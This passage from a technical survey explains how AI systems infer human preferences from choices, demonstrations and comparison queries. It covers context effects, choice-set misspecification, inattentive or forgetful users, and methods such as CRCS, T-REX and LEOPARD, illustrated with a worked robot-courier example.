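Adding a worse version of an option can also make people more likely to choose the original. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent choose London. The travel agent then adds a third trip, to London without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the inferior trip a decoy.

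Boltzmann choice can't produce the attraction effect, because adding an option always lowers the probability of every other option. LESS predicts the opposite effect. Suppose the courier's coin is worth 4, so that the straight route and a coin route both return 6. The system adds a decoy, a coin route that goes through the pothole and returns 0, with a similarity of 0.5 to the good coin route. Boltzmann choice still gives the good coin route almost 50 per cent. LESS lowers it to 40 per cent, because it gives less weight to a route when a similar one is available. A user subject to the attraction effect would pick the good coin route more than half the time.

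Two other context effects are well known. In the similarity effect, an option loses value because a similar one is available, as with the buses. In the compromise effect, a middle option becomes the most popular once there is a more extreme one on each side. A single simple rule may not explain all these effects. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proposes a rule that produces the attraction effect and proves that the rule can't produce the compromise effect. *DeepHalo* (2026) takes a more general approach. It corrects each option's value for every other option, every pair of other options, and so on. With ten options, each would need 511 corrections, so a designer has to limit how many other options a single correction can involve.

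### Choosing well with noisy perception

De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive model by Howes and others, in which people have stable preferences but perceive the options imperfectly. The user estimates each option's total value with a normally distributed error. They also compare the options one attribute at a time, judging which has more of it or whether they are about equal, and sometimes make mistakes. They then choose the option with the highest expected value given these estimates and comparisons.

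This can produce the attraction effect even in a rational user. A user may struggle to weigh a coin against four extra steps, but can easily see that one coin route avoids a pothole and the other, the decoy, doesn't. That comparison is some evidence that the first coin route is good, so its expected value rises. The straight route gains less because it is better than the decoy on steps and potholes but worse on coins.

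To predict a choice, the learner would have to average over everything the user might have perceived, which takes too much computation. De Peuter and colleagues instead train one neural network to estimate the expected values, and another to predict the choices that follow from them. They call the result the computationally rational choice surrogate, or CRCS. In an extended version, LC-CRCS, the weight the user gives each attribute also depends on the average of the available options, an idea taken from an earlier model called the linear context logit (LCL).

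They tested the models on four existing sets of human choices. The table gives the total loss on choices the models hadn't seen (lower is better).

| Data | Options per question | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
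| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS had the lowest or joint-lowest loss on three of the four datasets, 4 to 6 per cent below that of the Bradley-Terry model. LCL did best on the car dataset, possibly because there were too few examples to train the CRCS networks well. The hotel and property questions were designed to trigger context effects, so the gains on ordinary questions may be smaller.

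The difference was larger when the researchers checked the inferred preferences themselves. For the voting districts, people had judged which of two districts was more compact, and separate groups had ranked larger sets. The preferences that the Bradley-Terry model inferred from the pairs agreed with those rankings on about 58 per cent of pairs, compared with 81 per cent for CRCS. Each question showed only two districts, so the gain must come from modelling how people compare the two, together with the prior knowledge built into CRCS, rather than from the effect of a third option.

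CRCS also needed fewer answers. The researchers replayed the recorded answers of 75 people from the property study, choosing the most informative question each time. Over 25 questions, both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining answers better than the other models did.

None of these people compared trajectories. The closest test used plans for making molecules, where each plan was a series of chemical reactions. After learning a simulated chemist's preferences, the system recommended better plans for 100 molecules than a standard planner with fixed preferences. But the simulated chemist answered according to CRCS itself, so the test couldn't show whether real chemists choose that way. CRCS also works only with a fixed number of options. It could handle queries that always show three routes, but not a demonstration, where the options include every route the user might have taken.

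## Demonstrations as choices among everything the user could have done

A comparison query shows the user their options, but a demonstration shows only what the user did. To learn from it, the system has to assume what else they could have done. In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a formalism that makes this assumption explicit for many kinds of feedback. It has two parts. The choice set C contains the options the user chose from, whether or not the system showed them. The grounding function ψ links each option to a trajectory, so that the reward function can score it. The user then makes a Boltzmann choice:

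P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the model uses their average reward.

| What the user does | Choice set | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a comparison query | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory they could have produced | The trajectory itself |
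| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Staying where it is, or finishing what it had planned |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | What the robot did, or what the user had expected it to do |

Suppose a robot courier is at (0,1) and about to step into the pothole when the user switches it off. The learner infers that the user would rather have the courier stand still than follow its planned route.

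### The likelihood of a demonstration

For a demonstration ξ, the formula becomes

P(ξ | r) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every trajectory the user could have produced. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by imagining a user who settles for good enough, falling short of the best reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and they take the one with the most entropy, which assumes the least about the user beyond that average. To find it, one maximises −Σ p log p while holding Σ p and Σ p r fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p = βr + constant, so p is proportional to exp(βr). A larger ε means a smaller β.

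The sum makes demonstrations hard to use. If we limit the courier's trips to eight steps, the map allows 5,028 trips, of which 239 reach the destination. With β = 1, the user takes the straight route on only 22 per cent of trips and collects, on average, about 2 points less than the best possible. Allowing two more steps would multiply the number of trips by about ten. For a robot arm, researchers estimate the sum by sampling trajectories or by approximating the reward near the demonstration with a simple curve.

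Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, multiplies this likelihood by a prior. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and others introduced in 2008, instead looks for the single set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. For a reward w · φ(ξ), the gradient of the log-likelihood is

β × (features in the demonstration − average features the model predicts)

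The fit therefore raises the weight of anything the user collects more often than predicted, lowers the weight of anything they collect less often, and stops when the predicted averages match the user's. If the coin is worth 2, the user fetches it on 21 per cent of trips, and a learner that knows the other rewards and sees this share over many trips recovers the value of 2. But if the learner sees only a single demonstration of the straight route, which contains no coins, the fit would keep lowering the coin's value unless a prior stopped it.

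A variant treats each step as a separate choice among the available moves and scores each move by the most the courier can collect from then on. With β still at 1, a user modelled this way takes the straight route 48 per cent of the time. The same value of β can therefore describe quite different amounts of error, depending on what the designer assumes the user is choosing.

### What a demonstration adds to a comparison

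Suppose one user is asked to compare the straight route with a coin route that avoids the pothole, and picks the straight route. Another user demonstrates the straight route. The first user has preferred a trip that begins with segment A to one that begins with segment B, while the second has chosen the straight route over every other route on the map. The table shows what a learner can infer from each choice if it is unsure about one reward at a time, starts with even odds, and assumes β = 1.

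| What the learner is unsure about | After the comparison | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Is the coin worth 2 or 8? | 49 to 1 for 2 | 87 to 1 for 2 |
| Does the pothole cost 6 or nothing? | Even | 2 to 1 for 6 |
| Is arriving worth 10 or nothing? | Even | 10 to 1 for 10 |
| Is the coin worth 0 or 2? | 1.1 to 1 for 0 | 1.2 to 1 for 0 |

The comparison gives the learner no information about the pothole because neither route goes through it, and none about arriving because both routes arrive. The demonstration is informative about both because the user could have hit the pothole or wandered without arriving. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a robot that can walk around a rug or across it. A comparison between two paths that reach the goal shows only whether the user minds the robot crossing the rug, while a demonstration also shows that they want it to reach the goal.

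Neither kind of evidence narrows down the coin's exact worth much. The last row is even slightly misleading, since the coin is really worth 2. Even if the user never made mistakes, every coin value below 4 would fit both kinds of evidence, though the demonstration would rule out a user who gets more than 2 points of pleasure from hitting the pothole.

### Crediting the user with the wrong options

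The options a user turned down are evidence of their preferences only if the user could have chosen them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

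The same can happen with the courier. If a building hides the coin, a user who takes the straight route has told us nothing about what a coin is worth to them. A learner that assumes the user knew about the coin will still put the odds at 87 to 1 that it is worth 2 rather than 8.

Leaving out options causes a different error. The previous section considered only the straight route and the seven shortest coin routes that avoid the pothole, and the straight route gave odds of 197 to 1 that the coin was worth 2. If the user could have taken any of the 5,028 trips, the correct odds are 87 to 1, so the smaller choice set makes the learner overconfident. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, learners tended to be overconfident when they left out options the user had and underconfident when they added options the user lacked, as long as the best option was in both the learner's set and the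 user's.

The simulations used four grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. A program picked the best path from the user's choice set, and the learner interpreted that path using a different choice set. The researchers then planned a route with the resulting beliefs and measured how much reward it lost compared with a route planned from the beliefs of a learner that had the right choice set. A negative loss means that the wrong assumption happened to help. They simulated each kind of mistake 24 times.

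| The learner's mistake | Could the user take the best option in either set? | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options the user had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the user lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the user lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The last mistake is by far the worst. If the learner's set contains everything the user could have done, the user's choice is at least better than those alternatives. If the set also leaves out some of them, the user's choice can be the worst option in it. Suppose roadworks close a clear, straight road, and the user takes a longer route that hits a pothole once because the only other route hits it twice. A learner whose set includes the closed road but not the second route will infer that the user likes potholes, since they appear to have passed up a shorter road without any. In one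 of the simulations, a learner made this kind of error and inferred that the user wanted long paths and as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that using the wrong choice set does no harm on average if the user would pick the same option from either set and the designer is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero. This explains the mirror-image numbers in the first two rows of the table. The result offers designers little reassurance, because they have no reason to make both mistakes equally often. They are probably much more likely to forget that a user couldn't see the coin than to make the opposite mistake.

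Their advice is to assume a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since this makes the worst mistake less likely. This seems sensible, but following it did not prevent a large error in one of their tests. They simulated a user who considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a person might if they took "goal" to mean "finish". The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so this user did not consider it and demonstrated a long path through lava. The learner assumed too large a choice set, learned a badly wrong reward and lost 0.67.

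The typical run lost nothing with any of the mistakes, and a few extreme runs, including one that lost 24.7, account for most of the 2.06 average in the table. The researchers drew the choice sets at random in all four grids, so the table shows how bad each mistake can be but not how often designers make it. The table omits the easiest case to handle, in which the user does something outside the assumed set. The learner can then detect immediately that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

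### Users who overlook things

The peanut shopper lacked an option because they hadn't noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model this kind of inattention directly. Their driver plans with only some of the objects on the road in mind and acts as if the others weren't there. The probability of keeping a particular set of objects in mind is proportional to

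exp( reward the resulting plan really earns − number of objects in the set + habit )

The first two terms describe a sensible person who ignores whatever doesn't affect the plan. The habit term allows for bias. For instance, a driver from southern California might have learned to ignore ice.

They tested the model in a small grid world where the driver gains 100 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and may slip sideways on ice. A simulated driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drove over one patch but avoided another. A driver with a strong habit drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. From 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the learner could estimate their habits well for ice and cones, but not for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car loses so many points that the first term usually outweighs the habit,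 so drivers with different habits behave alike.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain such a driver by attributing unusual preferences to them. They generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The learner could add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones, and could adjust the driver's error rate and discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver used the two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver used the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

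This doesn't prove that no reward function would work, because the learner could change only those few numbers. A more flexible reward could come closer. By the relationship that Hejna and colleagues rely on, rewarding each action with the logarithm of its probability can reproduce any fixed set of action probabilities. But such a reward would only restate the behaviour and would be a poor guide on another road. It would also miss that this driver decides once per trip what to pay attention to. If they ignore one patch of ice, they are more likely to ignore the next, and a reward for each state and action can't express that.

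Banerjee and colleagues also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. No human drivers took part, and in every test the learner was given the true reward and had to infer only the habits. A system learning an inattentive person's preferences would have to infer the reward and the habits together.

### Users who forget

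A user can also notice something and then forget it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who stores everything they see in memory but has some probability of losing each memory at every step. The person then does whatever is best given what they still remember.

In the test, a simulated user in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, walk up the corridor and turn towards the matching object at the top. With perfect memory, the user glances into the room and goes straight to the right place. With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting at each step, it spends longer looking. At 70 per cent it sometimes walks back down to check again, and at 100 per cent it guesses without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might well infer from the extra visits that the user likes the bottom room.

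Zhu and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate while the user is still moving. Their method keeps a set of guesses about the rate and, for each guess, a set of simulated memories. It gives more weight to those that would have led to the user's latest action. Some rates, such as 40 and 60 per cent, are easy to confuse at first because they lead to similar movements, but after 100 steps the average estimate was within one percentage point of the true rate.

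They then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users where to go. These results depend on the user forgetting in exactly the way the learner assumes, and all the users were again simulated. The learner also knew the goal of the task and the layout of the maze, and inferred only how well the user remembered, so the results don't show whether the same method could infer what a forgetful person wants.

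### Users who are still learning what they like

Some people don't yet know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers best. An observer who treats every choice as an expert's will misread the early ones. The paper proves what an observer can learn from two kinds of user.

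The first is a no-regret learner, someone whose average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. An observer can do nearly as well as this user by assuming that the user's latest action is the best one, with a total loss at most 1 more than the user's own. But in general the observer can't learn how good the other actions are. A user who always takes the straight route would be a no-regret learner whether that route were the only good one or all the routes were equally good. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so no observer can tell which is true, however long they watch.

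The second kind of user makes Boltzmann errors using their current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. Such a user keeps trying worse options now and then, and how often they do so shows how much worse those options are. The observer counts how often the user takes each action and works backwards:

estimated reward of an action = (1/β) × log(share of choices) + constant

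Suppose you choose each day between the straight route and one coin route, with β = 1. For the first 20 days you think the coin is worth 8, and you nearly always fetch it. Then you realise it is worth only 2, and you fetch it on 12 per cent of days. After 200 days the observer estimates that the coin route is 1.4 points worse than the straight one. After 2,000 days the estimate is 1.9, close to the true difference of 2, because your early mistakes make up a smaller share of the record.

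Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way both for repeated simple choices and for tasks with many states, where states the user rarely visits count for less. The observer must know β, and the user must try every action at least once. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open whether an observer can predict the user's final behaviour equally well. It suggests that an observer may learn more from someone who keeps making small mistakes than from someone who has settled into a perfect routine.

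### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

If a user's routine reveals too little about their preferences, the system can ask for a demonstration from a different starting point. From the courier's usual start, a user who makes no mistakes fetches the coin only if it is worth more than 4. From (1,0), going home takes five steps directly and seven via the coin, so this user fetches the coin if it is worth more than 2. If this user goes straight home from the usual start but fetches the coin from (1,0), they must value it at between 2 and 4.

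*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a way to choose such environments automatically. The environments share one reward function but differ in where the user starts or what each action does. The aim is to use as few demonstrations as possible to learn a reward that leads to good plans in all of them.

Their learner begins by asking for demonstrations in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that it always picks the environment P with the greatest information gain:

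gain(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

Here v is a possible change to the reward weights. The numerator measures how strongly that change would affect the user's behaviour in P, and the denominator how strongly it would have affected their behaviour in the environments used so far. The gain is therefore large when P would reveal something about the reward that the earlier demonstrations barely showed.

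The paper proves that, after the first phase, the reward lost in the worst of the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In other environments, some loss may remain however many demonstrations are given, because behaviour there can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

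In tests with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the user couldn't reach any of the goals. A user who makes Boltzmann errors wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that they have no preference among the ordinary cells. In another test, every environment revealed the same information, so choosing carefully made no difference. The users were simulated here too, and all the environments were small.

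Villin and colleagues also consider a user who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or who makes more or fewer errors than the learner assumes. The learned reward then leads to plans about as good as the user's own behaviour, and further demonstrations don't improve on that. If only the error rate is wrong, the lasting loss is at most proportional to

(true β / assumed β − 1)²

so an assumption that is off by 10 per cent does little harm, while one that is off by 50 per cent can do 25 times as much. This result requires a single reward function, close to the true one, that explains what the user does in every available environment. A driver who overlooks ice, or a user who walks back because they have forgotten what they saw, may not fit any such function.

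## Combining demonstrations with comparison queries

When demonstrations leave a reward undetermined, a system can ask for another demonstration, as Villin and colleagues' learner does, or ask a comparison query. In the eight-step example, a demonstration picks one of 5,028 trips, so it could carry up to 12.3 bits of information. But the user has to steer the courier, and a slip of the hand looks just like a preference. An answer about two trips carries at most one bit, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put the yield of comparisons at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. But the user only has to watch, and the system can choose what to ask about.

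### A prior made from demonstrations

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, use demonstrations for the broad picture and comparisons for the details. Their learner starts with a prior P(w) over the reward weights and turns it into a first belief b₀ using the demonstrations:

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp( βD w · Σ φ(ξ) )

The sum is over the features of all the demonstrations, and βD is the rationality parameter for demonstrations. The learner then asks comparison queries, each time choosing the one whose answer it expects to be most informative, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each answer.

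The full demonstration likelihood divides by a sum over possible trajectories, and this sum changes with w. The formula for b₀ leaves it out. On the courier's map, the straight route returns 6 whatever the coin is worth, so without the sum, the learner infers nothing about the coin from a demonstration of that route. If βD is small, a designer can correct most of this error by measuring each feature relative to its average over the available trajectories.

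### A demonstration and then a comparison

Suppose the coin is worth either 2 or 8, with even odds. To keep the arithmetic short, the user can take only the straight route or one of the seven shortest coin routes that avoid the pothole. The user values the coin at 8, but steers with an awkward joystick (βD = 0.2) and ends up demonstrating the straight route. They then watch the straight route and a coin route on a screen, where they judge more reliably (β = 1), and pick the coin route. With the full likelihood, the learner's belief changes as follows:

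| Evidence | Probability if the coin is worth 2 | Probability if it is worth 8 | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the straight route | 0.176 | 0.060 | 2.9 to 1 for 2 |
| Picks a coin route over the straight route | 0.119 | 0.982 | 2.8 to 1 for 8 |

The comparison corrects the clumsy demonstration because the learner correctly treats the comparison as more reliable. If it used β = 1 for both, the demonstration alone would give the earlier odds of 197 to 1 that the coin is worth 2. The comparison would lower them only to 24 to 1, and it would take two more answers like it before the odds no longer favored 2. With a βD of 0.02, the demonstration would give odds of 1.1 to 1, so it would provide almost no information.

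Counting the same evidence twice does similar harm. If the learner used the right values of β but counted the demonstration twice, the demonstration would give odds of 8.5 to 1, and after the comparison the two coin values would be about equally likely. A designer can easily do this by accident, for example by using a demonstration in the prior and then adding "the user's route beats this other route" to the list of comparisons. Users can also cause it by repeating a habit, because five repetitions of the same habit aren't five separate pieces of evidence.

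### Why demonstrations should come first

If the demonstrations and queries are fixed, their order makes no difference, because Bayes' rule just multiplies the same numbers. Bıyık and colleagues prove a theorem about queries that the learner chooses as it goes. It says that a learner that collects demonstrations first gets at least as much information about the weights, on average, as one that asks its queries first. The proof splits the total into two parts:

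information from both = information from demonstrations + information the answers add to them

The first part is the same in either order, because the learner has no influence over what the user demonstrates. The second part is at least as good when the learner sees the demonstrations first, because it can then choose queries about what it still doesn't know, and it could always ask the same queries it would have asked without them.

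The argument is sound for a single query, but for a series it requires the learner to choose the best plan for the whole series. This learner instead picks the best next query each time, which can produce a worse series overall, and the paper notes that this method has no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the response models are right and that the user would give the same demonstration at any time. Someone who has just watched fifteen robot trajectories might well demonstrate differently, perhaps better.

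The researchers tested the order of demonstrations and queries in four simulated tasks, with one demonstration, 15 queries and 100 random reward functions per task. Putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly better estimates of the weights. Leaving it out made a much bigger difference, especially in the early queries.

In other simulations, one demonstration and 10 queries let the learner estimate the weights as accurately as 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. Three demonstrations were better than one in the landing task and during the first 10 queries of the driving task, but worse in the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

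In a study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, amounts that had worked about equally well in simulation. The participants judged that the robot did the task better after the combined training, and more of them wanted to use that method again. When the block was in a new place, the robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. But people didn't find the combined method any easier to use. Many struggled to steer the arm for the demonstrations, and each new query took about 45 seconds to generate.

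### Imitating first and comparing later

Ibarz and colleagues had combined the two sources differently. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert playing an Atari game. They then used Christiano and colleagues' method to fit a reward function to comparisons of 1.7-second clips, and improved the policy with that reward.

Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the system made no progress with comparisons alone because all the clips showed equally poor play. In Q\*bert, it did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. For most of these results, a program answered the comparisons according to the game's score. Human answers gave clearly worse results in three games.

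The basic version uses the demonstrations to train the policy but not the reward function. Ibarz and colleagues therefore also tried adding automatic comparisons in which a clip from the expert always beats a clip from the newly trained policy. This improved results in the games that are hard to explore but worsened them in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, demonstrations worsened results even without the automatic comparisons.

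### Ranking the demonstrations

A poor demonstration is more useful if it is labeled as poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) presented T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function with the usual logistic formula, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher total reward.

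Suppose a user demonstrates three trips that all deliver the parcel and avoid the pothole. The trips take 12, 10 and 8 steps, and the user ranks the shortest one highest. A learner that imitates the best trip takes 8 steps, while one that fits the ranking learns that steps are bad and can work out that the 4-step route is better than any trip it has seen. But the ranking gives no information about the parcel or the pothole, because all three trips treat them the same way. The user's choice to deliver the parcel and avoid the pothole is also evidence of their preferences, and a learner that only compares the trips with each other ignores it.

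On eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game, produced by partially trained agents and ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 32,346 against 800 in Q\*bert. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. It did slightly better than the demonstrations in Pong, but its learned reward was higher for long games that neither player won.

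The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked when up to about 15 per cent of the pairs were ranked wrongly. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they got between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, but for most games Brown and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs of short excerpts. Each excerpt inherits the rank of its demonstration, so a poor excerpt from a good game can be ranked above an excellent one from a bad game. A Bayesian learner that treated these pairs as 6,000 independent answers would be far too confident. T-REX returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty, so this overconfidence isn't visible in its output, but the repetition still adds no new evidence.

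A later method, D-REX, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as disturbing the demonstrations to create a ranking artificially. This makes sense if disturbing a demonstration makes it worse, but the learner can't use the ranking to find out which of the demonstrator's own habits the user would prefer it to drop.

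### One loss for both kinds of evidence

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that a learner trained in stages may forget what the demonstrations taught it, or never use it. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all the evidence into rankings and fits them together. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the robot has done itself, and bad demonstrations, which show what to avoid, below it. A comparison is a ranking of two segments. For each trajectory ξ that ranks above others, the model gives the probability

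exp(βR(ξ)) / ( exp(βR(ξ)) + Σ exp(βR(ξ′)) )

where the sum runs over the trajectories ranked below ξ. The loss is minus the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, plus a penalty for sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. If the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. Jeon and colleagues' formula for demonstrations has the same form, but it sums over everything the user could have done. LEOPARD sums only over trajectories it has seen, which makes the calculation manageable.

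The researchers compared LEOPARD with a method that learns from demonstrations first and comparisons second. They also tested LEOPARD with only demonstrations and with only comparisons. The combined test used half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only test and half as many comparisons as the comparison-only test. The table shows average final scores over 16 runs (higher is better), with the rival method at its best setting for each task.

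| Task | LEOPARD, both | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, comparisons only | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (Half Cheetah) | 5,650 | 5,020 | 4,960 | 1,540 |
| Walking near a cliff | 670 | 580 | −252 | 1 |
| Moon landing | −140 | −34 | −163 | −1,720 |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 2,630 | 3,000 | 1,510 | −766 |

LEOPARD clearly beat training in stages, but it also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which staged training couldn't use. The case for combining demonstrations with comparisons is weaker, since demonstrations alone did better on two of the four tasks and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers to comparison queries, so the demonstrations were probably better than most people could give.

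Good demonstrations matter more in LEOPARD than in T-REX, because LEOPARD ranks them above the robot's future behaviour as well as its past behaviour. Suppose a user demonstrates an eight-step coin route for a coin worth only 2. When the courier later discovers the better, straight route, LEOPARD ranks it below the demonstration. Comparisons can correct this, but they have to outweigh the incorrect ranking.

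### Using a demonstration to decide which steps matter

Gao and colleagues consider a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. An answer about two segments doesn't show which steps the user liked or disliked, so they use a demonstration to guess. For each step in a segment, their method searches for the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The weight of the step is then

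exp(−d/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all steps in the segment)

where the designer chooses τ. The segment's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, so steps that resemble the demonstration count for more.

Given one demonstration and 100 comparisons, the method had the highest success rate on six of eight simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded at closing a box 47 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the next best method. Many of the other gaps were smaller than the variation between the five runs, and the competing methods in these tests learned from comparisons alone. Gao and colleagues report that, in most cases, their method also beat methods that use both demonstrations and comparisons.

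The weights make sense when a few well-executed moves decide whether a task succeeds, but less so when the user is objecting to a mistake. Suppose the user demonstrates the straight route and then prefers segment A to segment C, which goes one step north and then into the pothole. Both segments share the first step, so with ordinary sums it cancels out and the preference counts against the step into the pothole. With the weights, if the step into the pothole is at distance 1 from the demonstration and τ is 1, it gets only 27 per cent of C's weight. The first step gets 73 per cent in C but 50 per cent in A, so it no longer cancels, and the preference counts against it almost as much as against the step into the pothole.

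### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

All these methods take the demonstrations as evidence about every feature. But someone concentrating on speed may drive over a pothole because they weren't watching for it. A learner that assumes they were watching will infer that they hardly mind potholes, and will need its first few queries to correct that mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the learner work out which features the user neglected and ask about those.

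An earlier method of theirs detects neglected features from how much they vary in the demonstrations, and a language model flags features as irrelevant to the task. The learner then edits the belief it formed from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about features the user handled well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves it most uncertain about the neglected features, so its usual method of choosing queries selects queries about them.

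The learner can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. To model the answer, Merker and colleagues give each feature l its own rationality parameter:

P(user picks ξ₁ over ξ₂) = logistic( Σₗ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(ξ₁) − φₗ(ξ₂)) )

A βₗ of zero means that the user ignores feature l in this answer. Every feature has the same β unless the learner gives instructions, in which case only the features it asked about have a β above zero.

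In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, plans based on the edited belief scored 13 per cent higher after five queries than plans from the standard approach of Bıyık and colleagues, and 11 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 31 per cent, after four queries. When the learner wrongly inferred that the user had neglected a feature, it discarded useful information and initially performed worse than a learner that had inferred correctly.

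Asking users to focus worked less well in the long run. When they had neglected only one feature, the scores rose at first and then fell. The courier example shows why. Without instructions, a user who compares the straight route with a coin route picks the coin route 12 per cent of the time if the coin is worth 2, and 98 per cent if it is worth 8. If the user thinks only about coins, those figures rise to 88 and 99.97 per cent. The answer then confirms that the user likes coins but gives almost no information about whether a coin is worth four extra steps.

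The researchers also tested both ideas with 12 people, who answered ten queries about each neglected feature. The edited belief and the instructions each led to significantly better rewards, and using both improved the rewards further. The instructions made the queries easier to answer and lowered the perceived workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but people didn't significantly prefer having them, and some wanted to balance the features themselves. A program generated the demonstrations, and the researchers told the learner which feature had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether the learner can identify what a real person's demonstrations neglect.

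Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with 12 others who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm in an earlier study. Answering queries was far less physically demanding, scoring 4 points compared with 32 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was also lower, at 17 compared with 24, but this difference was not statistically significant and nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded physical effort.

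## Which comparison to ask next

Merker and colleagues steer their learner towards the features a user neglected, but the learner still picks the question with the highest expected information about the reward, which isn't always the question that most improves the plan.

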